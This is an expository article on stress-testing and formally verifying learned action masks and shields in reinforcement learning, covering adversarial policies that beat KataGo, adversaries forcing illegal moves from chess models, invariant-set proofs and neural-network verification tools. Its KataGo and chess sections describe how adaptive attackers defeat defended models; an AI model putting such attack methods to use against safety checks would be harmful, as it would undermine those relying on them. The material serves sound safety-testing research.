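*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It treats everything random in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers, as the moves of an opponent, and trains this opponent by reinforcement learning. The training rewards the opponent for causing a failure and penalises each move, usually by −log p, where p is the move's probability, so less likely moves receive larger penalties. If a run ends without a failure, a further penalty for how far it stayed from one helps guide the search.

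The most likely failing run is a plausible accident that engineers can study, but its probability understates the failure rate. For the cautious vehicle at distance 15, that run is to accelerate four times immediately, which has a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The actual failure rate is a hundred times higher because the vehicle can wait any number of steps before it starts accelerating.

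### The attacks on KataGo

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing both depend on knowing how likely each case is in ordinary use. An opponent who wants the system to fail doesn't choose cases according to those probabilities. The best-known experiments with such opponents involve KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained networks to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. The first one won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat this adversary, but it beat KataGo by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

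Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. This rule is a hand-written action mask, and it stopped the adversaries from winning by that trick. But when the researchers repeated the attack against the masked program, a new adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, even though KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. This adversary let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it.

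In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-made ring positions to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo uses.

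| Defence | KataGo's or new program's search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The December 2023 version never lost to the original ring adversary, and the attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of the defences stops an attacker who adapts. The 81% attack took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

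In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, KataGo's developer explained that ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays against itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. There are a huge number of ring positions, and any one adversary probably finds and exploits only one or two of the flaws. If so, each repair removes only a small part of F, the set of errors.

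According to KataGo's training log, the main training run for the public version switched to transformer networks in August 2026. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* provides some evidence that this could help. It reports that a network with both transformer and conventional blocks defended better against the ring adversary than a conventional one. But the ring adversary was an existing attack, and the earlier defences also handled existing attacks well. The 2024 transformer's 78% loss rate is a good reason not to assume that the switch has solved the problem.

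### Recent results on chess models and a wind farm

A chess experiment is closer to the problem of a learned mask, because the model has to learn which moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 language-model-style networks on records of legal games. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the most data chose a legal move 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

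The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. At each turn it picks the move that maximizes the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply. Against a model trained on ten million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97.2% of 1,000 games. If each move independently had a 99.75% chance of being legal, a model making 75 moves would err in about 17% of games, so most of the effect comes from the adversary's choice of positions rather than the length of the games.

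One model, trained on 16 million human games, did much better in games that began with openings from its training data. The adversary beat it in under 40% of those games, but in 86.4% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model appears sound because its moves keep bringing games back to positions like those in its training data. Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

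A controller for a physical system can fail in the same way. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes adversaries trained against controllers that steer wind turbines to produce more power. It reports that one controller excelled in clean simulations, but that four of the adversaries reduced its output almost to that of a farm with no steering.

### What a search can and cannot settle

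A single genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a mask has no false allows, however many clean episodes came before. Automated searches don't always make clear whether a counterexample is genuine. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that alters risky recorded states to reach unfamiliar ones, and records a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold. Such a violation could be a false alarm by the risk estimator, or could occur in a state that the agent can never reach, so a tester should replay it in the simulator from a valid starting state.

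A search that finds no violations is much harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the search was. Balogh and Jelasity tested the model trained on human games against several opponents, each time after 20 random opening moves. An adversary designed to disrupt the model's internal representation of the board forced an illegal move in 8.0% of games, and one that played the moves to which the model gave the lowest probability did so in 16.5%. An opponent playing random legal moves forced one in 24.4%, and the strongest adversary in 66.7%. Testing with only the first two would have greatly underestimated how often an opponent could force an illegal move.

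Le and colleagues accept this limit for their own method, which first checks a simplified graph of the agent's behaviour and searches further if it finds no violation. They write that finding no violation in the graph does not establish safety, because the recorded runs behind it may have missed critical states. Even a search that has found every known fault can miss others. After nine rounds of training, the defended KataGo beat all eight of the earlier adversaries it had trained against, but a later adversary won 81% of games against it.

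## What a proof about an action mask has to show

A search that finds no errors doesn't show that none exist. A proof can, but only for an exact statement, and "the mask is safe in every possible state" is too vague. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For a mask, the system is the network, and the *environment model* describes which states can follow each state and action. The property has to specify which states it covers, which states count as unsafe, and how long safety must last.

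### Choosing the declared state set

The *declared state set* is the set of states for which a proof claims safety. The widest choice is every input the network accepts. The vehicle's learned mask accepts any two numbers, so a verifier could report that the mask permits a speed of 5 at distance 12, where stopping takes 15 units. This is true of the network but irrelevant to the vehicle, whose speed never exceeds 4. Such counterexamples are a bigger problem for masks that take images, since very few combinations of pixels are pictures of anything. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that finding the input regions over which a property should hold can be a problem in itself.

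The claim can be unprovable even when only the physically possible states are declared. The vehicle has 105 such states. In 10 of them, including speed 4 at distance 5, it will crash whatever action it takes, so no mask can prevent a crash from all 105.

A narrower choice is the set of states that the vehicle can reach from its starting states. If it starts from a standstill at distance 20 and obeys the exact mask, it can reach 75 states. This set depends on both the mask and the starting states. Under the learned mask the vehicle can also reach speed 4 at distance 5, so working out the reachable states involves finding the mask's errors. A vehicle that always starts from a standstill at distance 14 or less is safe under the learned mask, because it can't get up to speed 3 by distance 9 and so never reaches the states where the mask is wrong. That guarantee no longer holds if the vehicle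 starts at distance 15.

A practical declared set therefore includes more than the reachable states, so that a short formula can describe it, but leaves out the states from which a crash is unavoidable. For the vehicle, the formula d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 describes such a set. It holds in 95 states, 20 of which the vehicle never reaches from a standstill. Including those 20 matters only if the mask errs in one of them, because the proof then fails even though the vehicle would have been safe.

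The formula also has to use the right variables. A mask based only on distance treats a vehicle at distance 4 with speed 1, which may keep its speed, the same as one at distance 4 with speed 3, which must brake. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study cars whose state records only their position. They prove that a shield can enforce limits on acceleration if it stores the last two positions, and limits on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) if it stores the last three. They also prove that storing fewer positions is not enough for some of these limits.

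The specification's units also matter, because developers usually rescale a network's inputs before training. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, states its specification in clinical quantities and treats the rescaling step as part of the network to be verified. A doctor can then check the declared set without knowing how the network encodes its inputs.

### Conditions for lasting safety

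A state with no violation can still make a later one unavoidable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases safety on *invariance*. For a mask, an invariant set is a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as the agent takes only actions the mask permits.

Let K be the proposed invariant set, X₀ the set of starting states and U the set of unsafe states. Let M(s) be the set of actions that the mask permits in state s, and N(s, a) the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in s. The proof has to establish four conditions:

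1. *Start*: every starting state lies in K, or X₀ ⊆ K.
2. *Safety*: K contains no unsafe state, or K ∩ U = ∅.
3. *Choice*: every state in K has at least one permitted action, or M(s) ≠ ∅ for all s in K.
4. *Closure*: every permitted action taken in K leads only to states in K, or N(s, a) ⊆ K for all s in K and all a in M(s).

N(s, a) contains a single state for the vehicle, but in other systems it can contain many. In the car game that Cano and colleagues use, the environment adds a disturbance to every commanded move, so closure has to hold for every possible disturbance, however unlikely.

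If all four conditions hold, the system stays safe forever. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

- The first state s₀ lies in K, by the start condition.
- Suppose that the state s_t lies in K after t steps. By the choice condition the mask permits at least one action there. Whichever permitted action the agent takes, the next state s_{t+1} lies in K, by closure.
- Every state of the episode therefore lies in K, and by the safety condition none of them is unsafe.

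The proof uses only one fact about the policy, which is that it chooses among permitted actions. It therefore holds even if the policy is random, badly trained or trained to crash. Developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof, but they would have to repeat any tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about shields, whose guarantee holds during and after training.

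Closure requires that *all* the permitted actions keep the system inside the set, so a single false allow in K breaks it. What control engineers call a *control invariant* set requires only that every state in it has some input that satisfies the constraints and keeps the system inside. Control invariance is a fact about the environment and doesn't depend on the mask.

The four conditions also make the problem much easier to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise properties, which concern single decisions, from multi-step properties, which concern whole trajectories. Tools for step-wise properties are the most mature, but the survey notes that a policy can pass at every step and still fail over a long run. An invariant set avoids this problem because choice and closure each concern a single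 step but together cover episodes of any length.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a property of this form for a learned filter that corrects another controller's commands. The filter's certificate covers every starting state in a set defined by linear inequalities, and every command that the other controller might propose.

### Checking the vehicle's two masks

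For the vehicle, K is the set of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

| Speed v | Distances in K | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 to 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 to 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 to 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 to 20 | 15 |

The exact mask, which permits a new speed v' if and only if d ≥ v'(v' + 1)/2, meets all four conditions:

- *Start*: the vehicle starts from a standstill, and K contains every state with speed 0.
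- *Safety*: v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, so no state in K has a negative distance.
- *Choice*: braking from speed v gives v' = v − 1, for which the mask requires d ≥ (v − 1)v/2. This is exactly the condition for being in K, so braking is always permitted there. (At speed 0, braking leaves the speed at 0, which is permitted at any distance.)
- *Closure*: after a permitted action the new distance is d − v', which is at least v'(v' + 1)/2 − v' = v'(v' − 1)/2. The new state therefore lies in K.

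The learned mask meets the first three conditions for the same reasons, since it agrees with the exact mask for all new speeds up to 3, but it breaks closure. K has 95 states with three actions each, and in three of these 285 state-action pairs the learned mask permits an action that leads to distance 5 with speed 4, where K requires a distance of at least 6. These are the mask's three false allows at distance 9, and any one of them would make the proof fail.

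### How far ahead a mask has to look

A simpler mask might permit every action that doesn't crash the vehicle immediately, which means every action with d ≥ v'. Suppose the vehicle is at distance 4 with speed 3. If it keeps its speed, it moves to distance 1 without crashing, so this mask permits the action. But from distance 1 with speed 3, even braking moves the vehicle two units and into the wall, so the mask forbids all three actions. Braking one step earlier, at distance 4, would have avoided the crash.

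Checking more steps helps. Each mask in the table permits an action if the vehicle can avoid a crash for a given number of steps, counting the action itself.

| Steps checked | Distance required for a new speed of 4 | False allows among the 285 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

The three-step mask is identical to the learned mask because the network lacks the term ReLU(v' − 3), which is the distance covered in the fourth step. Four steps are enough for this vehicle because it can always stop in that time. A vehicle with a higher top speed would need more, and for many systems nobody knows the right number. Using an invariant set avoids having to choose a number of steps.

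Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The shield forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. If the valve opened at 97 litres, the tank would not overflow in the first second, but it could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

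### Masks that forbid too much

A mask that forbids every action has no false allows, so it satisfies a specification that only rules those out. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) defines a shield that gives the agent a list of actions as correct if the list never contains a wrong action. An empty list always meets this definition, so the paper separately requires the list to contain every correct action. Alshiekh and colleagues instead require at least one available action at every step.

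This condition is easy to overlook when writing a mask by hand. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues propose masks whose rules refer to what has happened so far, and write one for the same water tank. The agent may choose "open" if the level is at most 93 and the valve is already open or has been closed for three seconds. It may choose "close" if the level is at least 4 and the valve is already closed or has been open for three seconds. They assume that at least one action is always available. But suppose the agent has to choose one of the two every second and opens the valve at level 93. A second later the level can be 95. The mask now forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. Both level thresholds are sensible for switching the valve, but the mask also applies them to leaving it as it is.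 A check of the choice condition would have found this problem.

Even the choice condition doesn't guarantee a useful mask. If a mask only ever lets the vehicle stand still, all four conditions hold, with the 21 states of speed 0 as K. To rule this out, a specification needs a fifth condition, the converse of closure:

*Permissiveness*: for every state s in K, the mask permits every action a for which N(s, a) ⊆ K.

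K must also be as large as possible, or the stationary vehicle would pass again. The exact mask meets this stricter standard. It permits 255 of the 285 pairs, each of the other 30 leads out of K, and no sequence of actions can keep the vehicle safe once it is in any of the ten states outside K. Cano and colleagues call such a mask *maximally permissive*. A learned mask that required a distance of 11 for speed 4 would satisfy the four safety conditions but would not be maximally permissive, because it would forbid three pairs that the exact mask permits. Its safety proof would still hold, and the developer would know exactly what the extra caution ruled out. The opposite extreme is a shield that never interferes with the agent, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the transparent shield. It is generally not correct.

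A shield can be guaranteed to be both safe and fully permissive only if the specification forbids accidents absolutely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always achieve both when accidents may happen with some tolerated probability. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to go down either of two roads, each road offers one action that certainly causes a crash, and the tolerated probability is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one road, whichever it is, stays within the limit. But a shield that permits both actions also permits a policy that always crashes, so a safe shield has to block at least one of them and therefore interferes with an acceptable policy. For masks with a tolerated accident rate, there is therefore no single best answer to what counts as "not needlessly restrictive".

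### When nobody has written the rule down

Someone has to supply U, N and K for the proof. This is hard if developers trained the mask because they couldn't write the rule themselves. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "chicken-egg problem" because people use machine learning where a precise definition is hard to write, but verification requires one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that specifying the right answer for every input is no easier than programming the solution directly. The problem is worse for masks, because anyone who had an exact mask to compare the network against could use it instead, unless it was too slow or needed information that the agent lacks.

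Verifying a mask requires an independent specification. The training labels can't serve as one, because they cover only the recorded states, and neither can the mask's own answers. Writing a specification is often feasible, because a definition of "unsafe" is often much simpler than the mask. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the learned part unspecified. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object, which can be stated without reference to machine learning. For the vehicle, U is d < 0, and the environment model is two lines of arithmetic. K is harder to guess, but it follows from U and the environment model, and an algorithm can compute it for small models.

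Many masks are learned for reasons other than a missing rule. In civil engineering the checks are slow, and in Visual Sudoku the agent can't read the digits directly. Han and colleagues write the preconditions by hand, so that part of the specification already exists.

When an agent has to infer facts about its environment, developers can write the specification over the state of a simulator, which contains those facts. For Visual Sudoku, the specification would require that, for every board and every picture of that board, the mask permits an action only if the rules permit it on that board. The rules are simple, but "every picture of that board" is hard to specify because it requires a mathematical description of how people write digits. A proof covers only handwriting that fits this description. A robot's camera poses the same problem with lighting, dirt and weather.

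The environment model can also be missing. Krasowski and colleagues require one that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and say that their methods don't apply without it. They also note that practitioners often use a weaker definition of safety, *passive* or *legal* safety, which doesn't count accidents that others cause and the agent can't prevent. This is a reasonable way to make a proof possible in traffic, where no car can be safe from every other driver, but the proof then doesn't rule out all collisions.

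Another approach is to prove properties that any correct mask must have. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) checks whether learned models of physical systems obey laws such as the conservation of energy. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which deals with ground movement in earthquakes, notes that its specifications are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that satisfies them can still be wrong. In the vehicle example, someone who doesn't know the braking formula can still require that a speed permitted at one distance is also permitted at any greater distance, that a lower speed is permitted wherever a higher one is, and that no permitted action causes an immediate crash. The learned mask satisfies all three in every state and still lets the vehicle crash. Such properties are worth checking because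 a violation reveals a definite fault, but proving them does not prove closure.

Researchers have also tried to learn the specification itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network as part of the property to be proved. The driving network must slow down whenever this second network recognizes a stop sign. The paper requires the two networks to be trained on different data, which helps avoid systematic errors, but the proof doesn't cover signs that the second network misses.

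Geng and colleagues derive specifications from *activation patterns*, which record which units inside the network are switched on. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an activation pattern covered 32.43% of the input region where the advice is a weak left turn, while specifications based on small neighbourhoods around three known examples covered 4.23%. But the activation pattern comes from the network being verified, so a proof shows only that the network gives the same answer for all inputs with that pattern, and that answer may be wrong.

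Other methods infer rules from data. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications automatically and reports that they outperform expert-written ones in four domains. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes extracting logical formulas from records of past behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. Rules inferred this way have the same gaps as the records. If the vehicle's records contain no speed above 3, the learned mask's own formula fits all of them, so it could well be inferred as the specification. The mask would then pass verification.

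A written rule has the advantage over a network that people can read it. An engineer who sees that the formula requires a distance of 9 for speed 4 can add 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 and notice that it should be 10. Such review is especially important because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes, safety requirements rarely arrive as complete formal specifications. They are scattered over regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. Someone has to compare the formula with all of these before a proof about it is useful.

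## Checking a neural network over a whole region of states

The vehicle's declared set has 95 states, and a loop can check them all. A real vehicle measures distance and speed on continuous scales, so even one metre of road contains infinitely many states. Verification tools therefore check a whole region of inputs at once.

### The query

Almost every tool answers the same kind of question. The user supplies a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and asks:

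Is there an input x in X for which f(x) lies in Y?

A "yes" answer comes with a counterexample, an input x in X that violates the property. A "no" answer proves that the property holds for every input in X. Marzari and colleagues explain that users normally describe X with linear constraints on the inputs and Y with linear constraints on the outputs.

The choice and closure conditions from the previous section fit this form. Suppose a mask computes one score per action and permits every action that scores 0 or more. Choice fails if K contains a state in which all the scores are negative, so Y is the set of outputs with only negative scores. Closure takes one query per action, to check whether K contains a state where the action scores at least 0 and leads out of K. Whether the action leads out of K depends on the state, not on the mask's output, and the tools' common file format used to have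 no direct way to express a condition that combines the two. Ladner and colleagues describe a workaround from one benchmark, whose designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs. A new version of the format, released in 2026, also accepts queries about several networks at once.

For the vehicle, an action leads out of K exactly when the exact mask forbids it. The exact mask can be written as a network too, by adding the term that the learned mask lacks. The two scores are

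L = d − v' − ReLU(v' − 1) − ReLU(v' − 2)

E = L − ReLU(v' − 3)

where L belongs to the learned mask and E to the exact one. A false allow is a pair (d, v') with L ≥ 0 and E < 0, and the query asks whether X contains one.

### Exact encodings

A network consists of weighted sums, which are linear, and ReLU units, which are not. But each ReLU unit has only two modes: *active*, where its input z is positive and it outputs z, and *inactive*, where z is negative and it outputs 0. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can answer the query quickly.

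One way to use this is to hand the modes to a logic solver. For a unit with input z and output y, the solver gets the statement

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)

and searches for a combination of modes that allows a counterexample. With n units there can be 2^n combinations. The vehicle's two scores use three units, so there are eight, of which only four can occur (v' up to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and above 3). For 300 units the number is about 2 × 10^90.

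*Mixed-integer programming* represents the mode by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit has the same mode throughout the region and needs no δ. Such a unit is *stable*, and all others are *unstable*. Tight limits on z make more units stable, which reduces the number of cases before the search begins.

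In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that general-purpose solvers did badly at the case analysis. They gave each solver eight simple queries about aircraft networks with 300 units each and allowed four hours per query. Two of the four logic solvers answered none, and the others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases.

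Their own program, Reluplex, answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts with values violating some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex also allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and repairs that in the same way. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split on that unit, checking its two modes separately. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the modes of all the others.

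### Bounding the outputs

*Bound propagation* avoids the case analysis. It carries lower and upper limits through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. It computes the lower limit of a weighted sum from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights, and does the reverse for the upper limit. A ReLU unit then replaces negative limits with 0.

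Take the box with d from 7 to 9 and v' from 3 to 4. Here v' − 1 lies between 2 and 3, and v' − 2 lies between 1 and 2, so

L ≥ 7 − 4 − 3 − 2 = −2

L ≤ 9 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 3

The same calculation puts E between −3 and 3. These limits are inconclusive because they don't rule out L ≥ 0 together with E < 0. The limits on L can't be tightened, because L is −2 when d = 7 and v' = 4, and 3 when d = 9 and v' = 3. The box contains both permitted and forbidden actions.

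In larger networks the limits are usually also too wide, because intervals don't capture how quantities that depend on the same inputs vary together. L − E equals ReLU(v' − 3), which lies between 0 and 1 in this box, but the separate limits on L and E show only that it lies between −5 and 6.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps each limit as a formula in the inputs. All three units are active in the box, so L = d − 3v' + 3 and E = d − 4v' + 6. The difference L − E is v' − 3, and the method finds its correct range, 0 to 1.

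An unstable unit has no single formula, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose v' can be anything from 0 to 4. For the unit ReLU(v' − 2), the upper line is then v'/2. At v' = 2 the unit outputs 0, but the line allows 1. Errors like this add up over many units and layers until the tool can no longer prove a true property. The mixed-integer constraints give the same upper line if δ may take any value between 0 and 1.

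Every choice of α gives valid limits, but some choices give much tighter ones. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, searches for these by gradient ascent, the same kind of method used to train networks. If the search goes poorly, the limits may be wide, but they are still valid.

### Splitting what the bounds leave open

*Branch and bound* combines the two approaches:

1. Compute limits on the outputs for the region.
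2. If the limits exclude every forbidden output, set the region aside as proved.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from the region. If one gives a forbidden output, stop and report it.
4. If none does, split the region in two and repeat for each part.

A tool can split the range of an input, or split an unstable unit into its active and inactive cases. Once the tool has proved the property on every resulting region, the property holds for all of X.

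In the vehicle's box, v' is a whole number, so splitting on it leaves only 3 and 4.

| Region | Learned score L | Exact score E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d from 7 to 9, v' from 3 to 4 | −2 to 3 | −3 to 3 | open |
| d from 7 to 9, v' = 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | proved |
| d from 7 to 9, v' = 4 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | counterexample at d = 9 |

For v' = 3 the exact score is never negative, so the action is safe and a false allow is impossible. For v' = 4 the exact score is always negative, so the learned mask should forbid the action at all three distances. But the mask's score reaches 0 at d = 9. Running the network there confirms this, giving 9 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 0, so the mask permits the action.

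With linear formulas, a single split on whether v' exceeds 3 is enough to check all distances from 0 to 20 and all speeds from 0 to 4. If v' is at most 3, then ReLU(v' − 3) is 0 and the two scores are equal, so L ≥ 0 and E < 0 cannot both hold. If v' is 4, the conditions become d ≥ 9 and d < 10, and the only whole number that satisfies both is 9.

The tool needs to treat v' as a whole number here. If it treated v' as continuous, it could report d = 7.5 and v' = 3.5, where L is 0 and E is −0.5. The two formulas do give those values, but the vehicle never has that speed.

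Much of the recent progress has come from discarding more of a region at each step. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a region that are already known to be safe before splitting the rest. Its developers report that this more than halved the running time on networks that certify a controller's stability.

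### When listing the states is enough

If the mask has few possible inputs, as with the vehicle's 315 decisions, a verifier is unnecessary because a computer can check every input. A computer that evaluates a small mask a million times per second can check every combination of four variables with 100 values each in 100 seconds. This also requires far less trust in complicated software than using a verifier does.

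Checking every state individually becomes impractical as variables are added. At a million checks per second, eight variables with 100 values each would take about 317 years. Continuous inputs are harder still, because testing a grid of points leaves the states between those points unchecked. A computer can store only finitely many values, but five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers still have up to 2^160 combinations, which is far too many to check.

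Enumeration also remains useful for the discrete part of a mixed problem. If a robot has a continuous position and six operating modes, a developer can run one verifier query per mode, with each query covering the full range of positions.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. It belongs to a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, but which no known method always solves quickly. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network.

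To show that finding one is hard, they turned a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up these results for all n clauses. The total can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

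Each input must be exactly 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, requiring ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) = 1 ensures this. (This repairs the argument in the Reluplex paper, whose printed condition also accepts x = 0.5.) Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers.

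Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested mathematically whether artificial networks are hard to verify only when their weights are perfectly aligned. The test adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of a puzzle network, whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. The noise almost never changes the answer to the query, because the gap between solvable and unsolvable puzzles grows as fast as the combined effect of the noise. Therefore, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every network perturbed in this way. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and results on real networks vary enormously.

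### What makes a query slow

The number of inputs matters a great deal. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and in each region it is a linear formula. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the number of regions for d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer as growing no faster than

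n^((ℓ − 1)·d)

The obvious algorithm visits every region and solves a linear problem in each. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm is substantially faster in the worst case.

Since d and ℓ appear in the exponent, adding inputs or layers increases the computation much more than adding units does. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that, for shallow networks and two-level lattice networks, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of units if everything else is fixed. The 2026 competition included lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and several tools settled all 32 queries about them.

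The number of inputs also affects how tools split a problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 values would give 2^3072. PyRAT, another leading tool, splits the inputs of small problems and the units of larger ReLU networks.

Unstable units multiply the cases left to check. *Relusplitter*, a program that creates test problems for verifiers, isolates this effect by rewriting a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function. The property becomes harder to verify, although whether it holds does not change. Two masks that make identical decisions can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

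The width of the region matters because a wider region makes more units unstable. Katz and colleagues tested several widths on an aircraft network by checking whether its advice stays the same if every input changes by at most δ. For one starting point, the advice stayed the same at all five widths they tried.

| Largest change δ in each input | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
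| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

The widest region was ten times as wide as the narrowest in each of the five dimensions, and it took over 2,400 times as long to check. But it has 100,000 times the volume, so covering the same volume by checking many small regions separately would have taken longer.

Some requirements compare the network's answers at two states, such as the requirement that a speed permitted at one distance is also permitted at any greater distance. These are harder to verify because the tool needs two copies of the network, one for each state, which doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues tried a similar comparison across the whole input space and succeeded only on small networks.

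### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 and 2026

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of over two gigabytes. To save memory, developers trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement for the table. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes, and each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

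Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. They instead wrote ten properties, two of which require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead and such advice would be much like a false allow.

Checking the ten properties on the relevant networks took 171 queries, of which Reluplex settled 166. Proofs of the first property took 2.7 hours on average, and checks of it timed out on four networks. A counterexample to the eighth property confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations. The second property was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but this was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property didn't cover.

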